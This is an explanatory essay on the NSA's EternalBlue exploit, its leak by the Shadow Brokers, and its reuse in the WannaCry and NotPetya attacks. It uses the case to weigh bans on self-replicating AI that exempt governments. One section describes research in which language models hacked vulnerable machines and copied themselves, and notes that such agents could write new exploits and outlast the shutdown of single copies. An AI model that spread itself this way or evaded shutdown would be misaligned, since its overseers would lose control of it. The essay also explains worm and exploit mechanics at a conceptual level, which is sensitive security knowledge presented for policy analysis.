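# The EternalBlue leak and prohibitions that exempt state weapon developers

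## Exploits, worms and the question of state exemptions

EternalBlue is software for breaking into computers that run Microsoft Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence service, built it, kept it secret for about five years and then lost control of it. An anonymous group published it in April 2017, and within weeks others had used it in two attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, that made files unreadable on computers around the world. State agencies that build such tools are exempt from the laws that make it a crime for a private person to write and spread them.

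Some AI systems can now copy themselves from computer to computer. A law or treaty against such systems could similarly bind companies and individuals but exempt governments. Whether the governments' systems would then leak, as the NSA's tools did, depends on how the systems work, and explaining that requires a few terms from computer security.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Suppose an office keeps its documents on one computer and lets the others open them over the network. A program on that computer, the file-sharing service, waits for requests, each containing the name of a file. The programmers who wrote the service reserved memory for names of up to 250 characters but forgot to make the service check that each name fits. When a request arrives with a name of 2,000 characters, the service copies the whole name into memory, and the excess overwrites whatever was stored next to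 the reserved space.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do things its owner did not permit. The flaw has no effect by itself. Nobody in the office gives a file a name of 2,000 characters, so the service runs normally, perhaps for years.

If an outsider finds a vulnerability and keeps quiet, it is a zero-day, meaning that the software's maker does not know of it and no patch exists. Willcockson explains in *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, an article on American disclosure policy, that the name refers to the maker having known of the flaw for zero days. The term does not indicate how serious the flaw is.

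To get into the office's computer, the finder of the flaw needs an exploit, which is code that uses a vulnerability to gain access to a computer or control over it. A request stuffed with random letters will most likely just crash the service. The finder has to work out what sits beside the space for the name, then write the excess text so that it makes the computer run instructions of the finder's choosing. Making an exploit work every time, on machines with slightly different versions of the software, takes skilled work, which is a large part of what an agency like the NSA pays for.

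An exploit gets an attacker into a system, and the payload is the code that then carries out the purpose of the attack, which is rarely entry alone. One payload might copy an office's documents to a spy abroad and leave no trace. Another might encrypt them so that the attacker can demand money for the key. The same exploit can deliver either payload, so extortionists can reuse an espionage tool with very little rebuilding.

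Eventually the software's maker learns of the vulnerability from the original finder, a second finder, or a victim. Its engineers add the missing check and send customers a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability. Telling the maker about a vulnerability so that it can fix it is called disclosure. Finders who disclose usually keep the details from everyone else while the maker works on the patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities, gives makers 90 days to release one.

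A patch protects only the machines that have it. If an office puts off the update, its file-sharing service stays as open as before, and in one respect the office is worse off, because attackers can now compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Microsoft released the patch for the EternalBlue flaw on 14 March 2017, according to the company's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), but WannaCry still spread across the world two months later.

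### From exploit to worm

An exploit gets its user into one machine at a time, and the user has to pick each target and send the exploit to it. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. The worms relevant here combine an exploit with code that looks for the next machine.

*A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) divides the worms of its day into components. Apart from its payload, a worm needs ways to find targets, carry itself to them and start running once it arrives. In the office example, the worm on the first computer would try one network address after another, a method known as scanning, until it reached a machine running the same file-sharing service. It would use the exploit to send that machine a copy of itself and start the copy, which would begin scanning in turn, all without anyone having to click on anything.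 The paper found that the worms quickest to start running were those that attacked always-on services, and a file-sharing service is one of these.

Code Red, a 2001 worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software, reached about 360,000 machines in roughly twelve hours. Weaver and colleagues estimated that a faster scanner would have cut the time to less than fifteen minutes. A worm can also do damage without a payload. The Morris worm of 1988, which first brought worms to wide notice, and Slammer in 2003 both caused serious trouble just through the traffic and load their copying created.

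The components of a scanning worm can also be developed separately, which bears directly on EternalBlue. Only the exploit is specific to a particular vulnerability, so the scanning code, the copying code and the payload can be written and tested beforehand, then kept until a suitable exploit turns up. Whoever made the Slapper worm had already reused code this way by 2003, putting a new exploit into the source code of an older worm, Scalper. Weaver and colleagues concluded that an attacker who wanted to could release a worm almost immediately after a vulnerability was published.

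EternalBlue was an exploit that other people built into worms. The NSA did not publish a worm, and as far as the public knows, it used EternalBlue to enter machines it had chosen. But the exploit the agency wrote was the scarce part, and plenty of people could have produced the rest. This weakens the argument in the agency's favour that it did not write the code that spread from hospital to hospital.

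### Why agencies keep zero-days

Spies value zero-days because they work even on careful targets. A foreign ministry that installs every update on the day it comes out is still exposed to a zero-day, which is by definition a vulnerability its suppliers don't know about. Armed forces have similar uses for zero-days, such as disabling an opponent's equipment at a chosen moment. In both cases, a zero-day keeps its value only while it stays secret. Once the supplier releases a patch, the most careful targets are the first to be protected.

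Retention is a government's decision to keep a vulnerability secret for its own use. Rob Joyce, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, made the case for it in the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing to Do* (2017). The title refers to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), the US government's procedure for choosing between retention and disclosure. Joyce argued that exploits produce intelligence about who is behind an attack, evidence of crimes, and the means to respond to adversaries. He wrote that disclosing every vulnerability would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because criminals and hostile states would keep searching for their own. He added that the government cannot see what its adversaries have found, so its disclosures would probably not close the holes they use.

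Joyce's statement acknowledges a tension between the need for these tools and the duty to share knowledge of flaws with those who can fix them. It rejects withholding everything, a policy it says many nations follow, and adds that Joyce knew of no nation that discloses everything.

The tension arises because the foreign ministry and the agency's own citizens buy the same software. The maker sends one update to all its customers, so it cannot patch the file-sharing service in American hospitals and leave it open in the ministry. An agency that keeps the vulnerability secret therefore also leaves organizations at home exposed to a risk they don't know about and could do little about if they did.

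That exposure can lead to harm in two ways. The first is rediscovery, when someone else independently finds the same vulnerability. Joyce's remark that disclosures would seldom close the holes adversaries use amounts to a claim that rediscovery is uncommon, which can be tested empirically. The second is leakage, when a state's tool reaches people it was not meant for, whether through theft, sale or publication, or because a target captured it while the agency was using it. Leakage gives its recipients more than rediscovery does, because they get an exploit that the agency has already built and tested, while someone who rediscovers the missing length check must still build one. If Joyce is right that rediscovery is rare, that is no reassurance about leakage, because the agency's copy may be the only one there is to steal.

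Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, focused the company's complaint on leakage. He compared the leak to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen" (Fortune, 2017). Microsoft wanted governments to consider the damage to civilians from hoarding vulnerabilities, and called for an international rule requiring governments to report them to software makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. Microsoft is not a neutral party, since the flaw was in its own product. The missile comparison is also inexact. Unlike a stolen missile, a copied exploit can be used any number of times and passed on to anyone, and the agency may not notice the theft because it still has its own copy. However, a patch makes a computer immune to the exploit it was written against, and nothing comparable makes a city immune to missiles.

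### Exemptions, model weights and replicating AI

A state exemption is any feature of a prohibition that leaves a government or its contractors free to do what others may not. Some exemptions are explicit clauses that exclude intelligence or military work from a law. Others can have the same practical effect but follow from whom the rule covers. For example, a rule that applies only to companies that sell a product does not cover a ministry that builds the product for itself.

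The AI counterpart of the exploit file is a model's weights. Current AI models consist mainly of a very long list of numbers, which developers set by training, or repeatedly adjusting them against examples. The *Glossary* of the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, uses the US government's definition from a 2023 executive order, which describes weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. Here it is more useful to think of the weights as a file. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying the file costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

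People who steal a model's weights can also change the model. Some developers publish their models' weights on purpose, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes two points about this practice that would also apply to stolen weights. People who have the weights can remove a model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse harmful requests, far more easily than people who can only send it questions through the developer's website. Nobody can recall weights once they are out. A hosting site can take down its copy, which deters casual users, but this does not remove the copies that others have already downloaded.

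A replicating AI is an AI system that can copy itself to other computers and run there without human help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica, made up of not just the weights but also the application code around them and the software environment they need to run. The application code turns a model that produces text into an agent, a system that can type commands into a computer, read the results and decide on the next command.

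In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) distinguish the capability to replicate, which is whether a system would succeed if it tried, from the propensity, which is whether it tries. Replicating AI is defined by capability, so a system that copies itself only when its operator orders it to still qualifies, just as a worm is still a worm while it sits unused on its author's disk. Air and colleagues showed that the capability exists by having models break into deliberately vulnerable computers and set up working copies of themselves.

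The US government defines a worm as a self-contained program that replicates and uses networks to spread itself, a definition the IADC Lexicon's *Worm* reproduces. A replicating AI that breaks into the computers it copies itself to would meet this definition. But an ordinary worm carries only one or a few exploits, fixed when its author wrote it, and patching the vulnerabilities they use stops it. An AI agent may be able to find a vulnerability in an unfamiliar machine and write an exploit for it, so no single patch would stop the agent, and shutting down one copy would not stop the others.

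### What a ban with an exemption would have to withstand

Suppose a government, or a group of governments by treaty, bans private developers from making self-replicating AI but exempts states. Would the banned AI then reach the public from the states?

EternalBlue is the obvious reason to worry about state exemptions. A state was free to build what others could not lawfully build and spread, and it still reached criminals and foreign governments. The case does not settle the matter for AI, because three things would have to be true for the same thing to happen again. First, an exempt state would have to want a replicating AI badly enough to build one. The reasons for wanting a zero-day apply only in part, since a spy usually prefers a tool that stays where it was put. Second, the state would have to lose what it had built. Weights are far larger files than exploits, which could make them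 harder to steal unnoticed, though large files do get stolen. Third, whoever obtained the weights would need the computing power to run them, whereas an exploit runs on practically anything.

Even if all of this held, the exemption would be to blame only for harm that would not have happened without it. If a private developer broke the ban and released a replicating AI, or if one leaked from a state that had never accepted any ban, the public would be exposed whether or not the law exempted the government that passed it. A version of Joyce's objection about disarmament applies here, because a state that gives up replicating AI prevents leaks only from its own programme. The case for binding states therefore depends partly on how many of them would be bound.

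## EternalBlue from development to publication

### The flaw in Windows file sharing

EternalBlue exploited a flaw much like the one in the office example. A file-sharing server got a length wrong. Windows computers share files over a network using Server Message Block (SMB), a set of rules for exchanging messages. The flaw was in Microsoft's code for SMB version 1, an old version that Windows still supported so that it could communicate with older machines. MITRE, a non-profit that runs the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, lists the flaw as CVE-2017-0144. MITRE's *CVE-2017-0144* (2017) lists affected systems from Windows Vista to Windows 10 and Windows Server 2016, and the entry includes a US government severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

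The mistake was in how the server handled extended attributes, which are extra labels a file can carry. When a list of them arrived in a message, the server converted it from one format to another. If an entry ran past the end of the message, the server cut the list back to the last entry that fitted. It then had to update the list's length, which was stored as a 32-bit number, but it changed only the lower 16 bits, according to Microsoft's *Analysis of the Shadow Brokers release and mitigation with Windows 10* (2017).

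The effect is easier to see in ordinary digits. Suppose a clerk records the length of a list in an eight-digit box, which reads 00010200. The clerk cuts the list to 9,000 but updates only the last four digits, so the box now reads 00019000. The recorded length has nearly doubled even though the list is shorter. The server made the same mistake in binary. It set aside enough memory for the short list, then copied in data up to the longer length, so the surplus overflowed as the 2,000-character file name did in the office.

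The surplus came from the sender's message, so a skilled sender could use it to take control. A password gave no protection, because the server did the faulty conversion even for senders who had not logged in. Microsoft's bulletin on the flaw described an attacker with no account, although the government score lists "low" privileges as a requirement, which would mean that an attacker needs an ordinary account. The SMB server also runs in the kernel, the core of Windows that controls everything else on the machine, so a successful intruder had more power over the computer than its owner normally uses.

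Firewalls, which filter traffic between a network and the internet, limited the danger. Organizations normally use SMB only inside their own networks and block it at the firewall, so an attacker outside a well-run network needed some other way in first. But once inside, the attacker could move from one unpatched machine to the next.

After an intruder used EternalBlue to break into a computer, a second NSA program, DoublePulsar, gave them a hidden way back in, known as a backdoor. It accepted three commands, which made it confirm its presence, remove itself, or run code the intruder sent. Microsoft's analysis describes the backdoor that a related exploit, EternalRomance, planted in the file-sharing (SMB) software. That backdoor waited for a type of message that ordinary SMB traffic almost never contains. It existed only in memory, so restarting the computer erased it unless the intruder had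 added something more lasting.

The third command made DoublePulsar useful to people other than spies because it would run any code. Anyone who had EternalBlue and DoublePulsar could deliver their own payload without understanding how the break-in worked.

### More than five years of use

Most of what the public knows about the NSA's use of EternalBlue comes from former officials and employees who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post in May 2017. Goodin summarized their account for the technology site Ars Technica in *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft*. The agency used the exploit for more than five years, which puts the start in 2011 or early 2012.

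Early versions often crashed the computers they attacked. Staff nicknamed the tool "EternalBlueScreen", after the blue error screen that Windows shows when it fails. A crash could alert a target to the attack, and the agency at first required a senior supervisor to approve each target. Its programmers made the exploit more stable over the following years.

Some officials asked during this time whether the flaw was so dangerous that the NSA should tell Microsoft about it. These worries were strongest in the early, unstable period but continued afterward. One former employee described the fear that a target would notice the exploit and use it against the United States, in which case "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable". An attacker would have needed only one foothold in the department's network. The NSA nevertheless kept the vulnerability secret until it learned that somebody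 had stolen the exploit.

This employee described a fear that targets would capture the tool during an attack. Requiring a supervisor's approval was a sensible precaution, since fewer attacks gave targets fewer chances to catch it, but the rule could not prevent a copy from leaving the agency on an employee's storage device. The former staff may also have wanted to make the agency look careful, and Goodin could not get Microsoft to confirm or deny the part of the story about the company.

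### From the first leak to publication

The Shadow Brokers, an anonymous group that wrote in exaggerated broken English, first appeared on 13 August 2016. The Week's *How the NSA got hacked* recounts that they offered an archive of hacking tools for 1 million bitcoin, then worth more than half a billion dollars. They gave away some of the tools to show that the archive was real. These samples broke into firewalls and other network equipment from makers such as Cisco and Fortinet, and did not include EternalBlue.

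According to the Norwegian security company mnemonic (2017), no buyer came forward at the price the group wanted. Nicholas Weaver, first author of the 2003 worm taxonomy, doubted that the group had ever been after money, and in *Shadow Brokers Redux* (Weaver, 2017) he called the auction more of a publicity stunt. On 8 April 2017 the group gave away the password to the files it had been trying to sell, which Weaver took as confirmation.

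On 31 October 2016, the Shadow Brokers published a list of servers that the group said the NSA had broken into. On 7 January 2017, it announced another sale, of dozens of tools including DoublePulsar. Engadget's *'Shadow Brokers' dump of NSA tools includes new Windows exploits (updated)* (2017) cites the journalist Marcy Wheeler, who pointed out that the NSA must have known from then on that others had its Windows tools.

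Microsoft was due to release its monthly patches on 14 February but held them back that day. Its *February 2017 security update release* (2017) cites only a "last minute issue" that could affect some customers. A day later the company moved the whole batch to March. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft pushes back key Windows security update by an entire month* (2017), Microsoft had released patches every month since 2003 and had never cancelled a round before. Many outsiders later concluded that the company had needed more time to deal with a warning from the NSA. SiliconANGLE also reports that unnamed insiders blamed a fault in the system Microsoft uses to assemble its updates. Microsoft has not confirmed either explanation, and a build fault could plausibly have happened by chance in the same month as an NSA warning.

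On 14 March Microsoft published security bulletin MS17-010 and patches for the flaws behind EternalBlue and three related exploits, EternalRomance, EternalChampion and EternalSynergy. Microsoft usually thanks whoever reported a flaw, but this time it named nobody. When Goodin asked why, the company listed several possible reasons for leaving out a name, including that the finder had asked not to be identified.

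The former officials say the NSA found the flaw and warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, but none of them gave a date for the warning. A former senior Obama administration official recalled that the first leak, in August 2016, had already reduced the exploits' intelligence value, and that officials then decided to alert the affected software makers. Weaver thought the warning more likely came after the January listing. A January warning would have left Microsoft about two months to write and test a patch, while an August warning would mean the company took about seven months to fix a flaw it knew thieves could use. MITRE's record shows that the number CVE-2017-0144 was reserved on 9 September 2016, but this does not support the August date, because software makers reserve such numbers in batches and assign them to particular flaws later.

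The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April 2017, 31 days after the patch. It was Good Friday, and Weaver remarked that amateur attackers would be busy all weekend while many network defenders were away for Easter. The release also contained DoublePulsar, several other Windows exploits, and the NSA's notes on breaking into Middle Eastern banks. A program named FuzzBunch combined the Windows tools and let an operator choose an exploit and a payload and launch them at a target. The security researcher Matthew Hickey sent a reporter a video of FuzzBunch taking over a copy of Windows Server 2008. The Intercept's *Leaked NSA Malware Threatens Windows Users Around the World* (2017) quotes Hickey as saying that nation-state tools were now "in the hands of anyone who cares to download them".

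For most of that day, Hickey and others believed the exploits were zero-days. Late in the evening, Microsoft published *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017), which showed that the company had already patched most of the flaws, including the one EternalBlue used. The researchers had tested the exploits on machines without the March updates. The British security specialist Kevin Beaumont told the Associated Press, "I missed the patch," in *Microsoft says users are protected from alleged NSA malware* (2017).

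Even professional exploit testers had overlooked MS17-010, so it is not surprising that hospital administrators had too. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, credited the NSA with warning Microsoft but complained that no senior official had told the public how serious the flaw was. But attackers would have learned from a public warning which of the month's patches to study, at a time when only the thieves and perhaps a few others had a working exploit. That reason for silence had gone by 14 April, when owners of unpatched machines still had four weeks before WannaCry.

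On publication day, Microsoft told The Intercept that nobody except reporters had contacted it "in relation to the materials released by Shadow Brokers". That is hard to reconcile with the former officials' account. Both could be true if the NSA reported a flaw in SMB without mentioning the group or the stolen tools, which would be normal for a secret agency. Microsoft may also have been referring only to the files released that day.

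### How the tools got out

The earliest explanation to reach the press was that an NSA operative had been careless. In September 2016 four people with direct knowledge of the US investigation told Reuters that it was focusing on an operative who had left tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Probe of leaked US NSA hacking tools examines operative's 'mistake'*. Security Affairs, a security news site, put the mistake about three years earlier and added that the NSA had known about it all that time. Dark Reading's *FBI Probes Dumping Of NSA Hack Tools On Public Site* (2016) reported that the agency did not warn the makers of the equipment because its sensors had not detected anyone else using the tools. The sensors would also have detected nothing if a thief had only stored the tools or had used them where the NSA had no sensors.

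This theory was about the firewall tools leaked in August 2016, and it explains the Windows tools less well. An operative might leave behind the few exploits needed for one job, but the April release held a whole collection, along with notes on operations against banks. That mixture looks more like a copy of an internal store. Several writers therefore suspected an insider, among them James Bamford, who has written books on the NSA.

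Investigators found two people who had taken large amounts of secret material home. One, Nghia Pho, wrote software for Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit. Pho took classified documents home on paper and in digital form from 2010 to March 2015, and in September 2018 a judge sentenced Pho to 66 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*. The prosecutor said this had forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives. Pho told the court the goal was to work from home and earn a promotion, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

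If Pho is connected to the leak, it is through his home computer. According to Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Developer Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence* (2018), Russian state hackers broke into it on 4 October 2014 and took NSA hacking tools, after Pho had installed what seems to have been a pirated copy of Microsoft Office. An article reproduced in Packet Storm's *NSA Employee Gets 66 Months After Bringing Home Hacking Tools* calls it likely that these tools were among those the Shadow Brokers released in the summer of 2016. That is an inference from the kind of material and the unit it came from, and nobody has publicly matched the files.

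Harold Martin, a contractor, took secret documents and files home for far longer, from the late 1990s until August 2016. He worked for at least seven private companies that placed staff in government agencies, and spent part of that career supporting Tailored Access Operations. In July 2019, a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*.

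Martin came under suspicion because of a few Twitter messages to staff at Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company. According to the news site SOFREP, the messages arrived about half an hour before the Shadow Brokers announced their first release. Kaspersky traced the account to Martin and alerted the NSA. Axios' *Kaspersky Lab helped nab alleged classified data thief* (2019) notes the irony that Congress and the Department of Homeland Security had banned the company's products from federal computers over fears that it helped Russian spies.

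However, the evidence that Martin was the source is weak. The Shadow Brokers kept posting after his arrest and signed their messages with the same cryptographic key, so somebody else controlled the account. They could still have got the files from Martin, with or without his knowledge. But officials never found proof that he had shared the material with anyone, according to Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019). The German broadcaster DW reported that the judge acknowledged there was no evidence he intended to share it. Martin and Pho were both convicted of keeping secrets at home, and neither of the department's announcements mentions the Shadow Brokers.

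The dates do not settle the question either. Weaver noted that the bank files seemed to come from September 2013 and that the Windows tools also appeared to have been stolen that year. This does not rule out Pho's computer, which the hackers entered in October 2014, because the newest file in a stolen collection shows only the earliest time the theft could have happened. A thief in 2014 could have copied a folder last updated in 2013. The group may also have had more than one source, with the firewall tools coming from a forgotten server and the Windows tools from somewhere else.

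No one outside a few governments knows who the Shadow Brokers were. Weaver thought they were probably Russian, and many American specialists agreed, but David Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, said in 2019 that "we don't even know if it's the Russians". Weaver was puzzled about why a foreign intelligence service would give such tools away. Once they were published, neither the NSA nor the thieves could use them against careful targets. The release may have been a signal to Washington during the dispute over Russian interference in the 2016 election.

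All the published theories of the leak begin with a person whom the NSA had cleared to handle the tools and who then made a mistake or broke the rules. None requires an outsider to have defeated the agency's own defences. This matters for any rule that trusts states to keep dangerous software. Even if Pho and Martin had nothing to do with EternalBlue, Pho took secrets home for about five years and Martin for nearly twenty while working for or with the NSA.

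### The dispute over blame

Brad Smith, who compared the theft to the theft of Tomahawk missiles, called it part of a pattern, since WikiLeaks had published vulnerabilities from the CIA's stores earlier the same year. He wrote that Microsoft had "the first responsibility" for dealing with such attacks, but that customers shared it, because so many had not installed a patch that was two months old. He described Microsoft's responsibility in terms of its work since March: the patch, the updated virus scanner and the support staff. He did not discuss how the flaw had got into Windows or why it had stayed there so long.

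Critics took up that omission. The Intercept's *The Real Roots of the Worldwide Ransomware Outbreak* (2017) agreed with Smith that without the NSA's work there would have been no EternalBlue, and without EternalBlue no WannaCry that May. But it objected that Microsoft had sold the insecure code and then stopped fixing it for customers who had not bought a newer version. Many people had stayed on Windows XP, released in 2001, because they disliked its successor, Vista. Hospitals often could not upgrade because their specialized equipment and software might not work with a newer Windows.

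The March patches went to supported versions of Windows and to customers who paid Microsoft extra to keep supporting older ones. Other XP users got no patch, and on 14 April Microsoft advised people with older systems to upgrade. On 13 May, the day after WannaCry began to spread, Microsoft released free patches for XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003. An article in The Intercept treated this as proof that the company could have protected those users all along and had left them exposed as a business strategy.

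The criticism is fair, but it applies to only some of the exposed computers. In a later analysis, Microsoft identified Windows 7 as EternalBlue's target. Every Windows 7 user had been able to install a free patch since March. For those machines, the argument over blame is between the agency that kept the flaw secret, the company that created it, and owners who put off the update.

The NSA's decision not to disclose the flaw made Microsoft's support policy for XP much more harmful. Microsoft ended ordinary support for XP in April 2014, when the NSA had already been using EternalBlue for at least two years. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw in 2012, XP users would have received the patch in a routine monthly update, at no charge, and would have had five years to install it.

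Microsoft wrote the flawed code, but that does not excuse the NSA for keeping the flaw secret either. Every large piece of software contains undiscovered vulnerabilities, as any agency that decides to keep one knows. The length error had been in Windows for years without leading to a known mass attack, although a Chinese group had used related NSA tools from 2016. In April 2017, the leak let anyone download a tested exploit for the error, along with a backdoor and a program to run both.

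Weaver's view falls between the two camps. Weaver accepted the NSA keeping any number of zero-days that nobody else had, but thought it had to disclose a zero-day once it knew an adversary had it too. On the day of the leak, Weaver accused the NSA of failing to do this, then withdrew the accusation the next morning after learning of the March patches. Whether the NSA met Weaver's standard depends on how soon it contacted Microsoft after discovering the theft, and neither the NSA nor Microsoft has said when that contact took place.

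## What WannaCry and NotPetya took from the leaked tools

### WannaCry's parts

WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft's patch and 28 days after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. It was ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. Most ransomware of the time arrived by email and ran only after somebody opened an attachment. WannaCry was also a worm, so it could spread from one computer to another without anyone opening a file.

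WannaCry existed before the leak. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), a post by the security company whose employee stopped the outbreak, mentions a variant from February 2017. The US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks* describes two versions before the one that spread in May. The February version did not have EternalBlue, and few people outside the security industry noticed it.

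Microsoft analyzed the May version of WannaCry while the attack was still under way. Each new copy tried to reach a particular web address and began spreading if it got no answer. It ran the exploit against other computers on the local network and against random internet addresses, skipping ranges that ordinary machines do not use. Where the exploit worked, code that seemed to be adapted from DoublePulsar installed and started a new copy. WannaCry also encrypted the victim's documents, pictures and databases, deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps, and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, available in 28 language versions.

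In WannaCry, the attackers supplied the scanning loop and the ransomware, while the break-in and the installer came from the NSA's work. The attackers may not have used the Shadow Brokers' files directly. According to an FBI affidavit quoted in emptywheel's *In media res*, the security company RiskSense published source code for the exploit on 9 May, which its staff had reconstructed so that testers could check their clients' computers. WannaCry appeared three days later. RiskSense had a legitimate purpose, but publishing readable code also made it easier for anyone to build the exploit into other programs.

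As a way of making money, WannaCry did badly. By mid-June its victims had made 327 payments, worth about $130,000 in total.

### The web address that stopped it

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at Kryptos Logic who writes as MalwareTech, obtained a copy of WannaCry on the Friday afternoon and saw it trying to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address as part of his job. He had bought several thousand like it in the previous year, because infected machines that contact them reveal where they are. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) recounts that a colleague then reported that the registration had set off the encryption on everyone's computers. Hutchins ran WannaCry on a test machine and nothing happened. When he cut the machine off from the address and tried again, WannaCry encrypted the files, which showed that the registration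 had stopped the attack.

Hutchins thought the check was a clumsy attempt to keep researchers from studying WannaCry. Researchers run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and some sandboxes answer web requests even for addresses that do not exist. A program can treat such an answer as a sign that it is in a sandbox and shut down. Necurs, another piece of criminal software, does this with five random addresses. WannaCry used a single fixed address, so once Hutchins had registered it, every copy that could reach it shut down. Others suspect that WannaCry's creators wanted a way to stop it in an emergency.

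Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that somebody was bound to register the kill switch address, because researchers routinely do this. That is probably right, but the timing mattered. The address went live about seven hours after the first infections. Of the 34 English hospital trusts that WannaCry infected, 29 were in the north, the midlands and the east. NHS England believes this is because the worm reached them earlier in the day, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017).

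The kill switch was also fragile. Attackers repeatedly flooded the server at its web address with traffic, and if the server had gone down, new copies of WannaCry would have resumed encrypting and spreading. Network administrators could also disable the protection by accident, because blocking a malicious program's web addresses is normally good practice, so Microsoft asked them not to block this one. New variants appeared within days. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) describes one from 15 May that was almost identical except for a new address, which the company registered. Others later released versions that didn't check for an address, but by then many organizations had installed the patch.

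### Counting WannaCry's victims

The National Audit Office, which audits the UK government for Parliament, reports that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. US prosecutors put the figures at hundreds of thousands of computers and more than 150 countries. Much of the counting relied on connections to the server that Hutchins set up, but WannaCry shut itself down on any computer that reached that server. Gary Warner, the researcher quoted in Newswise's *Cybercrime expert says computer infection rate of WannaCry attack may not be*, therefore wanted to call these connections attempts rather than infections.

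Kryptos Logic thought 200,000 was too low, because hundreds of machines in one organization can share a single internet address. The company estimated that WannaCry encrypted files on a few hundred thousand computers and got into another two to three million without encrypting anything. It also estimated that the registered address had made 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections harmless. But MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017) reports only 416,989 connections to the same server by 19 May, excluding visits from web browsers. The larger estimate covers more days, but it depends on guesses about how often people restart their computers, and Kryptos Logic sells the monitoring service that collected the data. The estimate of a few hundred thousand encrypted computers is safer to rely on.

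The best records of the harm to victims come from England's National Health Service (NHS). WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the organizations that run hospitals and other services. (Tripwire's *WannaCry affected 34% of NHS trusts in England, investigation finds* gives 81, but the audit office's April 2018 edition gives 80.) It locked 34 of them out of computers. The other 46 reported disruption, in many cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five hospitals sent emergency patients elsewhere. The NHS recorded 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the real total at 19,494. At least 139 people with suspected cancer had an urgent appointment cancelled. No NHS organization paid the ransom.

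Nobody recorded WannaCry's costs to the NHS at the time. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) estimates them at £92 million: £19 million in lost care and £73 million in IT work. The first figure is based on an assumption that WannaCry disrupted 1% of all care for a week, and the second mostly on estimates of how much IT help organizations of different sizes would have needed afterwards.

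*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) instead used hospital records to compare the week of the attack with the rest of April to June. It found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, and valued the lost activity at £5.9 million (95% confidence interval £3.6 million to £8.2 million). Deaths in emergency departments did not rise, although the researchers call that a crude measure of harm. The £5.9 million leaves out family doctors and all computer repairs, so it does not refute the £92 million, but it is the only one of these figures based on observed changes in care. The health minister Ahmed (2025) was still giving the official £92 million estimate eight years after the attack, in *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament.

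Worldwide estimates are much rougher. A senior Justice Department official spoke of "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of dollars, and published totals range from $4 billion to $8 billion.

### NotPetya's parts

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, 46 days after WannaCry. It got in through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program, rather than through the leaked NSA tools. M.E.Doc had about 400,000 customers, by one estimate 90% of Ukraine's firms. Attackers had planted a backdoor in its updates by April or May. On 27 June, customers' computers downloaded what appeared to be a routine update and ran NotPetya.

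From there NotPetya spread through the victim's network in two ways. It attacked unpatched machines with EternalBlue and EternalRomance, and it logged in to other computers with stolen passwords. It stole the passwords using the same technique as Mimikatz, a tool a programmer had written in 2011 to demonstrate that Windows kept the passwords of logged-in users in memory, where an intruder could read them.

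NotPetya's payload looked like Petya, an existing criminal ransomware program, and demanded $300. But paying was useless, because NotPetya damaged the data beyond recovery. It also encrypted the part of the disk that a computer needs to start. Most specialists concluded that the attackers wanted to cripple Ukrainian organizations and had added the ransom note as a disguise.

| Part | WannaCry | NotPetya |
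|---|---|---|
| First entry | Probably computers with file sharing open to the internet | Poisoned M.E.Doc update |
| Leaked NSA tools | EternalBlue, code adapted from DoublePulsar | EternalBlue, EternalRomance |
| Spread without an exploit | None known | Stolen passwords, as in Mimikatz |
| Payload | Ransomware that predated the leak | Data destruction modelled on criminal ransomware |
| Brake | One unregistered web address | None found |

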